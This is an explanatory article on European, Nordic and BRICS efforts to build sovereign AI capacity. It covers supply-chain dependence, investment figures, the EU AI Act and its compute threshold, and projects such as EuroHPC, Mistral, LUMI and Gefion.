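# European, Nordic and BRICS efforts to build AI capacity of their own

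## Who supplies AI and who depends on the suppliers

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to develop, obtain or control artificial intelligence on its own terms. Governments took up the idea because a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make the most capable AI models and run most of the computers behind them. Since about 2018 the European Union, the Nordic countries, Canada and the BRICS group of emerging economies have tried to rely less on those companies by buying supercomputers, paying for models in their own languages and looking for partners.

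Governments vary a good deal in how much control over AI they want. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, treats sovereign AI as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, uses the term for a range of strategies that widen a country's room to decide for itself. Neither definition requires a country to make everything at home.

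### The AI stack

Chatbots depend on a long supply chain that engineers and officials call the AI stack. Minerals and energy are at the bottom, followed by chips, then data centres and the cloud services that rent out their computing power, then models, and finally the applications people use. A shortage in a lower layer limits everything above it.

Several countries mine the minerals, including Australia and Chile for lithium and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for cobalt. China is strongest in processing and refining, where Tanner and colleagues see the main risk of export restrictions and sudden price rises. But China relies on Germany and South Korea to purify about 69 percent of the silicon it uses, although it is the largest source of the raw material, according to Liu (2026) in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Data centres also need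 large amounts of cheap, reliable power, and Tanner and colleagues list Canada, the EU, the Nordic states and the United States as the strongest in energy.

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American companies such as Nvidia design the processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the advanced ones. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies, according to Chatham House. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea has the strongest position in supplying this memory. A Dutch or South Korean refusal to sell would therefore hurt Nvidia as well as its customers. China makes older generations of chips and is backing Huawei's Ascend processors as a replacement for Nvidia's. Apart from ASML,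 Europe is weak in the chip supply chain. It consumes about 20 percent of the world's microchips and manufactures 9 percent, mostly older types, according to figures cited by Tanner and colleagues.

Data centres and cloud services belong mainly to the American hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run data centres on the largest scale. According to N1's *Vujčić*, a Croatian account of a December 2026 speech by Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), about 75 percent of the world's high-performance computing capacity for AI is in the United States, 15 percent in China and less than 5 percent in Europe. These shares are based on where the machines are, not who owns them. Google announced in November 2025 that it would spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany by 2029, and Microsoft and Amazon made even larger pledges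 to India a month later. This capacity will count as German or Indian, although American companies will operate it.

Reliance on the hyperscalers varies even among neighbouring countries. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland estimated who hosts the public websites of national governments, using 23,876 web domains in 158 countries. Playtech's *Europa vrea să scape de dependența de giganții tech americani* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google host 56.1 percent of Finland's sites, 9.3 percent of France's and 2.9 percent of Germany's. The researchers attribute the differences to cost, because in a small country with high wages, running one's own servers is expensive and a local cloud company finds few customers. Their best method identified the host correctly in 83 percent of test cases, and it can miss an American provider that works through a local intermediary. Websites are also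 a fairly small part of government computing, so Germany's low figure is weak evidence about its use of American office software or AI.

The United States and China are far ahead in developing AI models. Quartz reports 50 notable new American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are the best-known developers in the blocs that want an alternative. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, somewhat reduce the leaders' control because no company can take back a copy that a user already has. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Tanner and colleagues count 818 million total downloads of Chinese models, 601 million of American models and 141 million of models from the EU.

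Applications are the layer most open to new suppliers. A hospital system in Portuguese or a tax assistant in Finnish needs local knowledge more than massive computing power, and Tanner and colleagues expect this is where most countries can realistically gain some control. AI use has spread faster than AI production. CNA's *AI adoption could boost euro zone productivity sharply, ECB's Vujcic says* (2026) reports that the proportion of euro area workers who use AI at work has risen from roughly a quarter in 2024 to over 50 percent, and that the euro area's bill for intellectual property has more than doubled since the start of the decade. ECB staff estimate that fast adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which has been running at only 0.5 to 0.6 percent. On those estimates, waiting for a European supplier would mean losing substantial productivity growth,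 and Vujčić advised against it.

### The money behind the suppliers

Investors put far more money into American AI companies than into any others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, contains these totals for private investment, in billions of US dollars:

| Country | 2025 | 2013 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 |
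| China | 12.4 | 131.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 34.1 |
| France | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| India | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 17.2 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 8.2 |

Europe as a whole attracted $20.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, more than China. This does not show that Europe spends more on AI overall, because the figures exclude the Chinese state's guidance funds, which invest public money both to earn a return and to serve the government's strategic aims. The research firm Quid, which compiled the data, counts deals such as venture capital and private equity in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the guidance funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion in AI firms. That $184 billion is more than all the private AI investment China received from 2013 to 2025.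 In March 2025, China announced another state venture fund, of $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies.

The correction is large, but even if the whole $184 billion had arrived in 2025, China's total would have stayed well below the American total for that year alone. Neither country's total includes what large companies spend on data centres out of their own revenue. Government contracts do little to change Europe's position. Stanford HAI estimates European public commitments to AI at about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024, and $1.6 billion of that came from the United Kingdom, which has left the EU.

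### The groups that want an alternative

The EU has 27 member states, a single market and the power to pass laws that bind all its members. Three of the five Nordic countries, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, belong to it. Norway and Iceland do not, but they take part in the single market through the European Economic Area and so adopt many EU rules. Nordic projects therefore fall only partly under EU policy. Canada belongs to neither group. It is a middle power, a state with economic or political weight but no frontier AI developer, meaning one whose systems are at or near the highest capability of the time.

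The BRICS take their name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Indonesia have joined since the start of 2024. Lists of members differ on Saudi Arabia, which received an invitation in 2023 and has not said clearly whether it accepted.

Unlike the EU, the BRICS include one of the two AI leaders, China. The EU can at least try to bargain with both China and the United States. The BRICS can offer their members a counterweight to the United States, but a Brazilian or Ethiopian ministry that switched from American to Chinese models under a BRICS programme would only be replacing one dominant supplier with the other. The members also don't all align with China; the UAE, for example, builds its AI industry with American partners.

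### Three kinds of dependence

A supplier can cut off access. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean factories needed to make chips, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Liu sees the episode as coercion through trade that broke up a regional supply chain. European officials got a closer example in June 2026, when a US government decision led the American developer Anthropic to block foreign access to its two most advanced models.

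A supplier can dictate terms without cutting anyone off. In 2024 Microsoft partnered with G42, the UAE's main state-aligned AI company. The UAE owns the buildings and machines through G42, while Microsoft runs the operations and cloud services and handles compliance under an agreement between the two governments. Tanner and colleagues judge that the UAE gained advanced computing power quickly but gave up many decisions on governance and security to get it. Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB, fears something similar for Europe and has described its gap in computing power as a bargaining chip against it (Stan, 2026, *Lagarde*).

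The remaining kind of dependence is legal. Under the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, American courts can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored. The law settled a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give prosecutors emails that it stored in Dublin. Government records kept in a local data centre are therefore still within an American court's reach if the operator is American.

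Each of these risks calls for a different remedy, though political speeches on sovereignty tend to blur them together. A downloaded open-weight model or a second supplier helps if access is cut off, even if both are foreign. Buyers get better terms when they can switch to another supplier. A foreign government's legal reach depends on who controls the data, so a new data centre on home soil does not limit it if a foreign hyperscaler runs the site.

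### What a middle power can do

Chatham House sets out four strategies for countries that cannot match the two leaders.

A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain and become indispensable there, as the Netherlands has done with ASML. This takes large investment and some luck, since nobody knows which component will matter in the 2030s. A country can also lose what it has built. The paper's example is DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million.

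A country can also align with one superpower in return for guaranteed access. Chatham House again uses the UAE as its example. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its investors, and had capital and energy to bargain with. A poorer country would get worse terms, and any junior partner suffers if the superpower's priorities change.

EU countries have gone furthest in pooling money, computers and bargaining power. Chatham House expects this to give the EU some autonomy and collective leverage, but not to make it a frontier leader. Chatham House also suggests that a few Nordic countries, with their cool climate, might agree on joint data centres more easily than a large and varied bloc could.

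A country can hedge by using several suppliers so that it can replace any one of them. Japan, for example, rents American computing power and uses American models, but also pays for Japanese-language models for its public services. Open-weight models make hedging cheaper, but a government still needs skilled staff to combine the different systems, and it may annoy all its suppliers.

In practice, countries combine these strategies. The Netherlands specialises through ASML and shares through the EU, and the UAE aligns with the United States while belonging to BRICS alongside China.

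Tanner and colleagues call complete independence in AI structurally infeasible for almost any country, and Chatham House says the same even of the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues argue that the critical layers of the AI stack cross borders and contain choke points that a single firm or country controls. Many of the inputs also become cheaper with scale, so a country that duplicated them would pay more for worse results and might end up with facilities that nobody uses. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, improves the layers where it can make a difference within three to five years, and buys from a range of suppliers for the rest.

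Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if governments replaced American suppliers, donate to both Brookings and CEPS. The two institutes say that no donation influenced the findings, and Liu, at Cambridge, also calls total self-reliance unachievable. The argument against total self-reliance seems right, but few governments propose to build every layer. Lagarde, in The Irish Times' *EU missing the boat on AI, Lagarde warns* (2025), asked for a minimum capacity in chips and data centres and for no single points of failure, which managed interdependence could easily accommodate. The main disagreement is over which layers deserve public money, and how much. Leading in a layer may not end dependence on foreign suppliers. Tanner and colleagues class the EU as a leader in every layer except chips, yet they also report that it imports over 80 percent of its technology.

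### Two questions for the evidence

Supporters of these programmes say that more suppliers mean healthier competition. Critics fear that each bloc will take its own approach to safety, the work of testing AI systems and preventing them from doing serious harm. Both claims are too vague to check as stated.

A new supplier backed by these programmes adds useful competition if some buyers choose it without being legally required to, if it could take over when a foreign supplier withdraws, or if its presence leads established companies to offer better prices or terms. A subsidised data centre with no customers meets none of these conditions. The added competition must also not push developers to shorten their testing or weaken their safeguards to keep up.

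European, Nordic and BRICS efforts to build their own AI capacity may fragment safety work. Tanner and colleagues describe the danger as isolated "AI islands" with incompatible standards. Safety work would be fragmented if developers could not meet one bloc's requirements without breaking another's, or if testing institutes and researchers stopped sharing methods, results and accident reports across blocs. Different rules alone would not fragment it. When two institutes test the same model in different ways and publish their findings, the public gets a second check on the model. Even if safety work did split, the cause might be the rivalry between the United States and China rather than the drive for separate capacity.

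## Europe to the end of 2025: from writing rules to funding computers

Before 2025 the EU responded to foreign AI mainly with legislation. About 450 million people live in its single market, and officials expected that companies wanting to sell there would build their products to European rules and then sell the same products everywhere, which would let Europe shape AI without making much of it. In 2019 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become president of the European Commission, called for an AI law modelled on the EU's data-protection rules.

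### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the Brussels effect. In its *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because one version of a product costs less than two. In its *de jure* form, governments write EU-style rules into their own law, often after lobbying by companies that already comply. The best-known case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it influenced laws in California and Brazil (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

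In Bradford's account, this requires a large market, a competent and strict regulator, and sellers who cannot easily take their business elsewhere and for whom making a separate product for Europe is hard or expensive. The last condition is doubtful for AI.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the draft AI Act and judged both forms of the effect likely for parts of it. A developer that wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version of a system may have to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of software. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this cost to matter most for medical devices, some worker-management systems and certain legal software, and less for credit scoring and government systems, which companies already adapt to each country.

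Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written before the Act's final text, is more sceptical, because altering software is cheaper than altering a production line. LinkedIn runs a single worldwide network, so EU rules on its hiring algorithms would probably change the whole site. But a contractor that builds a separate CV-screening model for each client can follow the EU rules for its European models and skip expensive requirements, such as human oversight, elsewhere.

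Sceptics who doubted that other governments would copy the EU's AI rules have mostly been right so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, identifies Peru as the only country with AI laws modelled on the EU's, and Canada and Brazil as the only ones drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died when its parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Brazil's was still in committee in mid-2026. South Korea did pass a general AI law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only 22 percent of the provisions they catalogued were binding law, and that the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those.

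The evidence on companies is harder to interpret. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that 47 percent of those citing the Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. But a Japanese or American firm with European customers has to follow the Act anyway, so citing it does not show that the firm gives its other customers the same protection, which a de facto effect requires.

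Crum doubts that AI fits the theory. Privacy law dealt with fairly familiar harms, but nobody yet knows which AI risks will matter most or which rules work. He expects governments to try different approaches, watch each other's results and borrow selectively, and he expects the EU to adopt ideas as well as supply them.

### How the AI Act reaches developers abroad

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of subliminal manipulation. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, need risk management, activity logs and human oversight. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry few or no new duties.

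ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. It did not fit this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses, so lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Developers must document these models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

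Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, these duties apply equally to any developer that offers a model in the EU, whether it is based in California or Paris. The Act also applies to foreign providers of AI systems if people in the EU use the output. It exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A company that never offers its model in the EU has no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission cannot order it to start selling there. The Act therefore gave Europe some influence over the AI it could buy, but no protection if a supplier left.

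The EU identifies AI models that pose systemic risk partly by the amount of computation used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the multiplications and additions that a chip carries out. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

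A computing threshold is easy to check, and officials can apply it before anyone has seen what the model can do. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, test of risk. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two further conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category.

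### Paperwork or a different model

Joel Christoph, a Harvard fellow who works on AI policy, argued in April 2026 that developers can vary their AI compliance by market, which was impossible with data protection. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his reasoning, firms rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data to satisfy the GDPR, and keeping a weaker parallel system would then have saved them nothing. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum. The model is the expensive part, so a second set of documents costs little extra. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might eventually require safeguards that alter the model itself.

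Schwab and colleagues also report the opposite argument, which M. V. Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program, had made in 2025. It concerns the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising models for each market would be costly, and companies that sign the Code will therefore use it as their baseline worldwide.

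The Code's contents partly support that reading. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists measures such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, training models to refuse harmful requests, widening access in stages and giving regulators a report before release. A developer can hardly filter training data for European users alone, and a risk evaluation that finds a dangerous ability in a model is relevant to users outside Europe too. However, staged access and the filters that block requests while a service is running are easier to limit to Europe.

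The Code is also narrower than the word "baseline" suggests. According to the Berlin think tank interface, its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and developers may show compliance in other ways. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI followed that December. Some of the Code's measures were therefore already practice at American companies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the Code will push developers towards measurably safer practices. That may happen, but the most likely gain is that companies will find it harder to drop precautions they adopted voluntarily.

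Developers can also withhold a product. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The dispute mainly concerned the use of personal data for training, so it is weak evidence about the AI Act, but it showed that at least one large supplier was willing to withhold a product from Europeans for a time. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the size of the market to prevent this.

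Christoph thinks Europe can still gain from the paperwork. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary for each safety evaluation that would name the version tested, the evaluators' access and the methods. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then use the European report without ordering another one, and developers would have a reason to prepare it for everyone.

### Early attempts to build

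Europe also tried to build infrastructure while it was writing these rules. France and Germany presented Gaia-X in June 2020. Its founders wanted common specifications and labels, so that a customer could combine services from many European companies, move data between them and know which country's law applied. Newspapers described it as a European answer to Amazon and Microsoft, but the founders never planned to build a rival cloud.

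Gaia-X fell short partly because its members disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted to keep American companies out, while others wanted every provider to follow the same rules. The association admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei as members, though it reserved board seats for European companies. Scaleway, a French cloud company that had helped found it, left in November 2021 in protest at the influence of the large foreign companies. Common specifications also do not make small providers cheaper, and a bank that wanted dozens of ready-made services still found them at a hyperscaler. The research firm Synergy estimates that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022.

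EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers. Seven governments signed its founding declaration in Rome in March 2017, and the EU set it up in law the following year. Officials argued that European scientists were sending their data abroad because the machines at home were too weak. The EU pays part of the price of each computer, the host country and its partners pay the rest, and they divide the computing time. By 2023 the partnership had put large machines into service in Finland, Italy and Spain, some of them among the fastest in the world.

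EuroHPC designed these computers mainly for science, such as climate simulation, and a start-up could not simply rent one for months at a time. In January 2024 the Commission proposed AI factories, centres that give companies and researchers access to a supercomputer, data and technical support. Governments changed EuroHPC's legal mandate that summer, and EuroHPC chose the first seven sites in December. The Italian and Finnish machines used Nvidia and AMD processors, so even this relatively successful programme depended on American chips.

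Private developers emerged separately. Three French researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. That September they released their first model, with open weights. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of the largest models, partly to protect companies like Mistral.

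In February 2024, weeks after negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began selling Mistral's most capable model through its Azure cloud. Several members of the European Parliament complained that France had defended a European champion that promptly partnered with an American company. The investment was small, and the British competition authority decided in May that the deal did not qualify for an investigation. Mistral also had a good commercial reason for the deal, since its potential customers already bought their computing from Azure. The result for European sovereignty was mixed, because customers could choose a French model but still paid an American cloud company. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder.

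Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, aimed its models at German companies and ministries that wanted control over their data. In November 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, with investors including Germany's Schwarz Group and Bosch and America's Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The German press later reported that only a fraction of the sum was equity, and that much of the rest was research grants and expected orders. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that owning a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. The company turned to software that helps clients run AI, including models from other developers.

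### DeepSeek and Stargate

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on mathematics and coding tests. One week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Investors had noticed the $5.576 million training cost in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. That figure assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour for 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export controls.

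According to DeepSeek's own report, the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying chips. That September, DeepSeek reported that R1's additional training had cost another $294,000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January that one of his company's leading models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train many months earlier. Because costs were falling every year, he considered DeepSeek's result roughly on trend. He had an interest in saying so, as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would mean that part of DeepSeek's progress depended on OpenAI's spending.

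DeepSeek proved that a skilled laboratory with a few thousand restricted chips could follow months behind the leaders and give away the result. That was encouraging for a company of Mistral's size. It remained unclear whether anyone could reach the frontier first with so few chips, or serve millions of users, since reasoning models need a lot of computing for every answer. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said his main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

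The release was awkward for the AI Act as well. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the EU threshold. The estimate leaves out R1's additional training, which was small by comparison. One of the most capable models in the world could therefore fall below the threshold that lawmakers had set to identify the most advanced ones. The Commission could still designate it, but would have to justify each such designation separately.

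A day after R1 appeared, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate beside President Trump. They said the venture would invest $500 billion in American data centres within four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. This too was a target, and Elon Musk, a competitor, said at once that the partners did not have the money. The partners expected frontier models to need far more computing than DeepSeek had used. Cheaper training gave them little reason to stop, because a company that can train more efficiently can also train a larger model.

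### The turn to spending

European leaders drew the same conclusion within weeks. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Emmanuel Macron called AI a question of sovereignty and said there was no such thing as "happy vassalage", according to Chatham House. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

Von der Leyen then launched InvestAI to "mobilise" €200 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), €20 billion of this would go into a fund for four AI gigafactories. Each would be a data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as an AI factory. Von der Leyen compared the plan to CERN, the shared physics laboratory near Geneva, and promised that both small and large companies could train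 very large models there.

In her speech, von der Leyen credited €150 billion of the €200 billion to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors that had announced its pledge the day before, and said that the Commission would add €50 billion. The Commission's first contributions would come from existing programmes, such as the EU's research fund, Horizon Europe. Member states could also redirect regional development money. Public funds would take on some of the risk to attract private investors.

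| Programme | Announced sum | Public money | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | €10 billion | All of it, from the EU and member states | The Commission hoped for over ten times as much private investment on top |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | Part of the Commission's €50 billion, first from existing programmes | €150 billion in company and investor pledges |
| Gigafactories, within InvestAI | €20 billion | No fixed share in 2025 | Private investors and later budgets |
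| Apply AI | About €1 billion | Existing EU programmes | No separate private target |

The Commission called the €10 billion for AI factories the largest public investment in AI in the world, though Stanford's estimate for China's state guidance funds is much higher. The gigafactory fund was even less certain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a year and a half after the launch the EU had committed €1 billion, which member states had to match, and another €4 billion depended on a budget that had not been adopted. The tender came only in the summer of 2026.

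In April 2025 the Commission gathered these promises into the AI Continent Action Plan, which aimed for at least 13 AI factories and up to five gigafactories. It also announced measures on data, training and wider use of AI, and a law on cloud and AI development meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission asked who might build a gigafactory and by June had received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. The applicants suggested investing more than €230 billion in total, but did not have to commit any money to take part.

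New data centres need customers, and many European firms had barely begun to use AI. The Apply AI strategy, which the Commission adopted in October 2025, was meant to increase its use in sectors such as health care, manufacturing and public administration. Its funding, about €1 billion, came from existing programmes. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, describes the strategy as an industrial policy "of sorts" that arrived just as the rollout of the AI Act seemed to stall.

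### Delaying the high-risk rules

Pressure to slow the Act came from several sides. Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI safety order in January 2025, and his administration objected to European regulation of American companies. European manufacturers and some member states also wanted more time. Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president whose 2024 report on competitiveness had set the new Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical newsletter article, notes that American companies produced 40 large models in 2024, while China produced 15 and the EU three, and argues that the Act would widen the gap. These figures are little evidence of what caused the gap, because the rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025 and Europe's shortage of capital and chips was much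 older.

Companies also lacked the technical standards they were supposed to follow to prove compliance. Europe's standards bodies did not expect to publish them until late 2026, after the main high-risk rules were due to start. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The proposal did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that applies most directly to American and Chinese developers. By late July 2026 an amended version had become law.

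## The Nordic countries, 2018 to 2026: shared supercomputers and language models

Nordic cooperation on AI began in May 2018, when ministers from the Nordic and Baltic countries issued a declaration agreeing to work together under Swedish leadership, hoping to stay ahead of the rest of Europe in digital development (Government of Sweden, *Sweden to lead AI cooperation in Nordic-Baltic region*, 2018). Most of the computers that followed came from outside this agreement, chiefly from EuroHPC, private companies that build for American customers, and a Danish foundation.

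### Small languages and cheap power

About 28 million people live in the five Nordic countries. Swedish has around ten million speakers, Danish, Finnish and Norwegian have between five and six million each, and Icelandic has fewer than 400,000. Language models learn from text, and less text exists in small languages. A Californian developer also loses little money if its chatbot writes poor Icelandic, so Nordic governments cannot assume that the market will serve them well. These governments can afford a supercomputer and a research team, but not a frontier model.

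The Nordic countries also have electricity to offer. Norway generates almost all of its power from water, and Sweden and Finland combine hydropower with nuclear and wind. Cold air makes it cheaper to cool chips. One developer in northern Norway has contracts at 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, against a European average of about 10, according to Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026).

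Denmark has a political motive too. President Trump's demands for Greenland made Denmark's reliance on American software look like a security risk, and in 2025 the Danish digital ministry announced that it would move its staff off Microsoft Office. The worry has since spread, and in March 2026 the Nordic prime ministers met Canada's in Oslo and promised open economies that "guard against dangerous dependencies" (Wawa-news, *Joint statement by the Prime Ministers of the Nordic countries and Canada*, 2026).

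### LUMI and its successor

LUMI, the region's largest public supercomputer, occupies a former paper mill in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC and a group of countries that included all five Nordic states bought it for about €145 million, and CSC, Finland's national computing centre, runs it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around 11,912 AMD processors, and it came into service in 2022. Researchers apply for time on LUMI. EuroHPC and the partner countries divide that time according to what each has paid, and companies can use a smaller part of it.

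LUMI's replacement, LUMI-AI, will be much more expensive and should have ten times the AI capacity. EuroHPC signed the €387.8 million contract for it in August 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC will own the machine and pay half, and Finland, Denmark, Norway, Estonia, Poland and Czechia will pay the other half. It should open to users in the second half of 2027. LUMI AI Factory's *Accelerating European AI innovation for research and development activities* (2026) lists the factory's services as free for start-ups, small and medium-sized companies, researchers and public bodies.

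Bull, which will build LUMI-AI, has belonged to the French state since March, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. The machine's AI and general-purpose processors will both come from AMD, an American company, so a US refusal to export them would stop it as surely as it would stop a machine built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

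Pooling gives a small country access to a larger machine than it would buy alone. Sigma2, the state company that supplies Norwegian researchers with computing, reports in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) that Norway is paying €20.4 million for a share of just over 3 percent. That share will give Norwegian users more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer. Hildegunn Vada, who heads Sigma2, calls computing power that is located in Europe and follows European rules digital sovereignty in practice, a definition that does not cover where the chips come from.

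### Sweden and Denmark buy their own

Sweden helped pay for the first LUMI but is not a partner in LUMI-AI. Its own AI factory, Mimer, will get a machine in Linköping that costs €29.76 million, about a thirteenth of the Finnish contract. EuroHPC pays half and the Swedish Research Council the rest (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC announced the order from Bull in April but did not name the chips. Linköping University hosts the computer and, together with EuroHPC, allocates computing time on it, mainly to start-ups and smaller firms.

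Mimer had already helped more than 200 European companies with data, training and access to existing computers. That suggests demand for advice, but because the service is free, it is hard to tell what the companies would pay. Erik Lindahl, who directs the host organisation, expects the supercomputer to help Sweden "develop sovereign language models" (NAISS, *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*, 2026).

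A foundation, rather than the EU, provided most of the money for Denmark's Gefion supercomputer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, provided DKK 600 million, and the state's export and investment fund added DKK 100 million, according to Converge Digest. The total was about €94 million. The foundation and the fund set up the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), which owns and operates the computer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Danish king inaugurated Gefion in Copenhagen in October 2024.

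Gefion contains 1,528 Nvidia H100 processors and sits in a Copenhagen data centre owned by the American company Digital Realty, as Data Center Dynamics reported. A landlord that supplies space and power does not normally control its tenants' data, so the CLOUD Act is less of a concern here than with an American cloud service. Novo Nordisk uses the computer for drug research, and AIwire (2025) lists universities, start-ups and government institutions among DCAI's other customers. Because DCAI has customers as well as grant holders, Gefion is a better test of demand than a free machine, although Novo Nordisk, its best-known customer, belongs to the foundation that paid for the computer.

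### Norway's commercial data centres

The largest Nordic sites are in Norway and have little to do with public research. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, near the Arctic port of Narvik, with the data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. They planned to install 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026. According to *Nova trka za veštačku inteligenciju*, in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, OpenAI then delayed signing, Microsoft became the main partner, and OpenAI settled for renting capacity.

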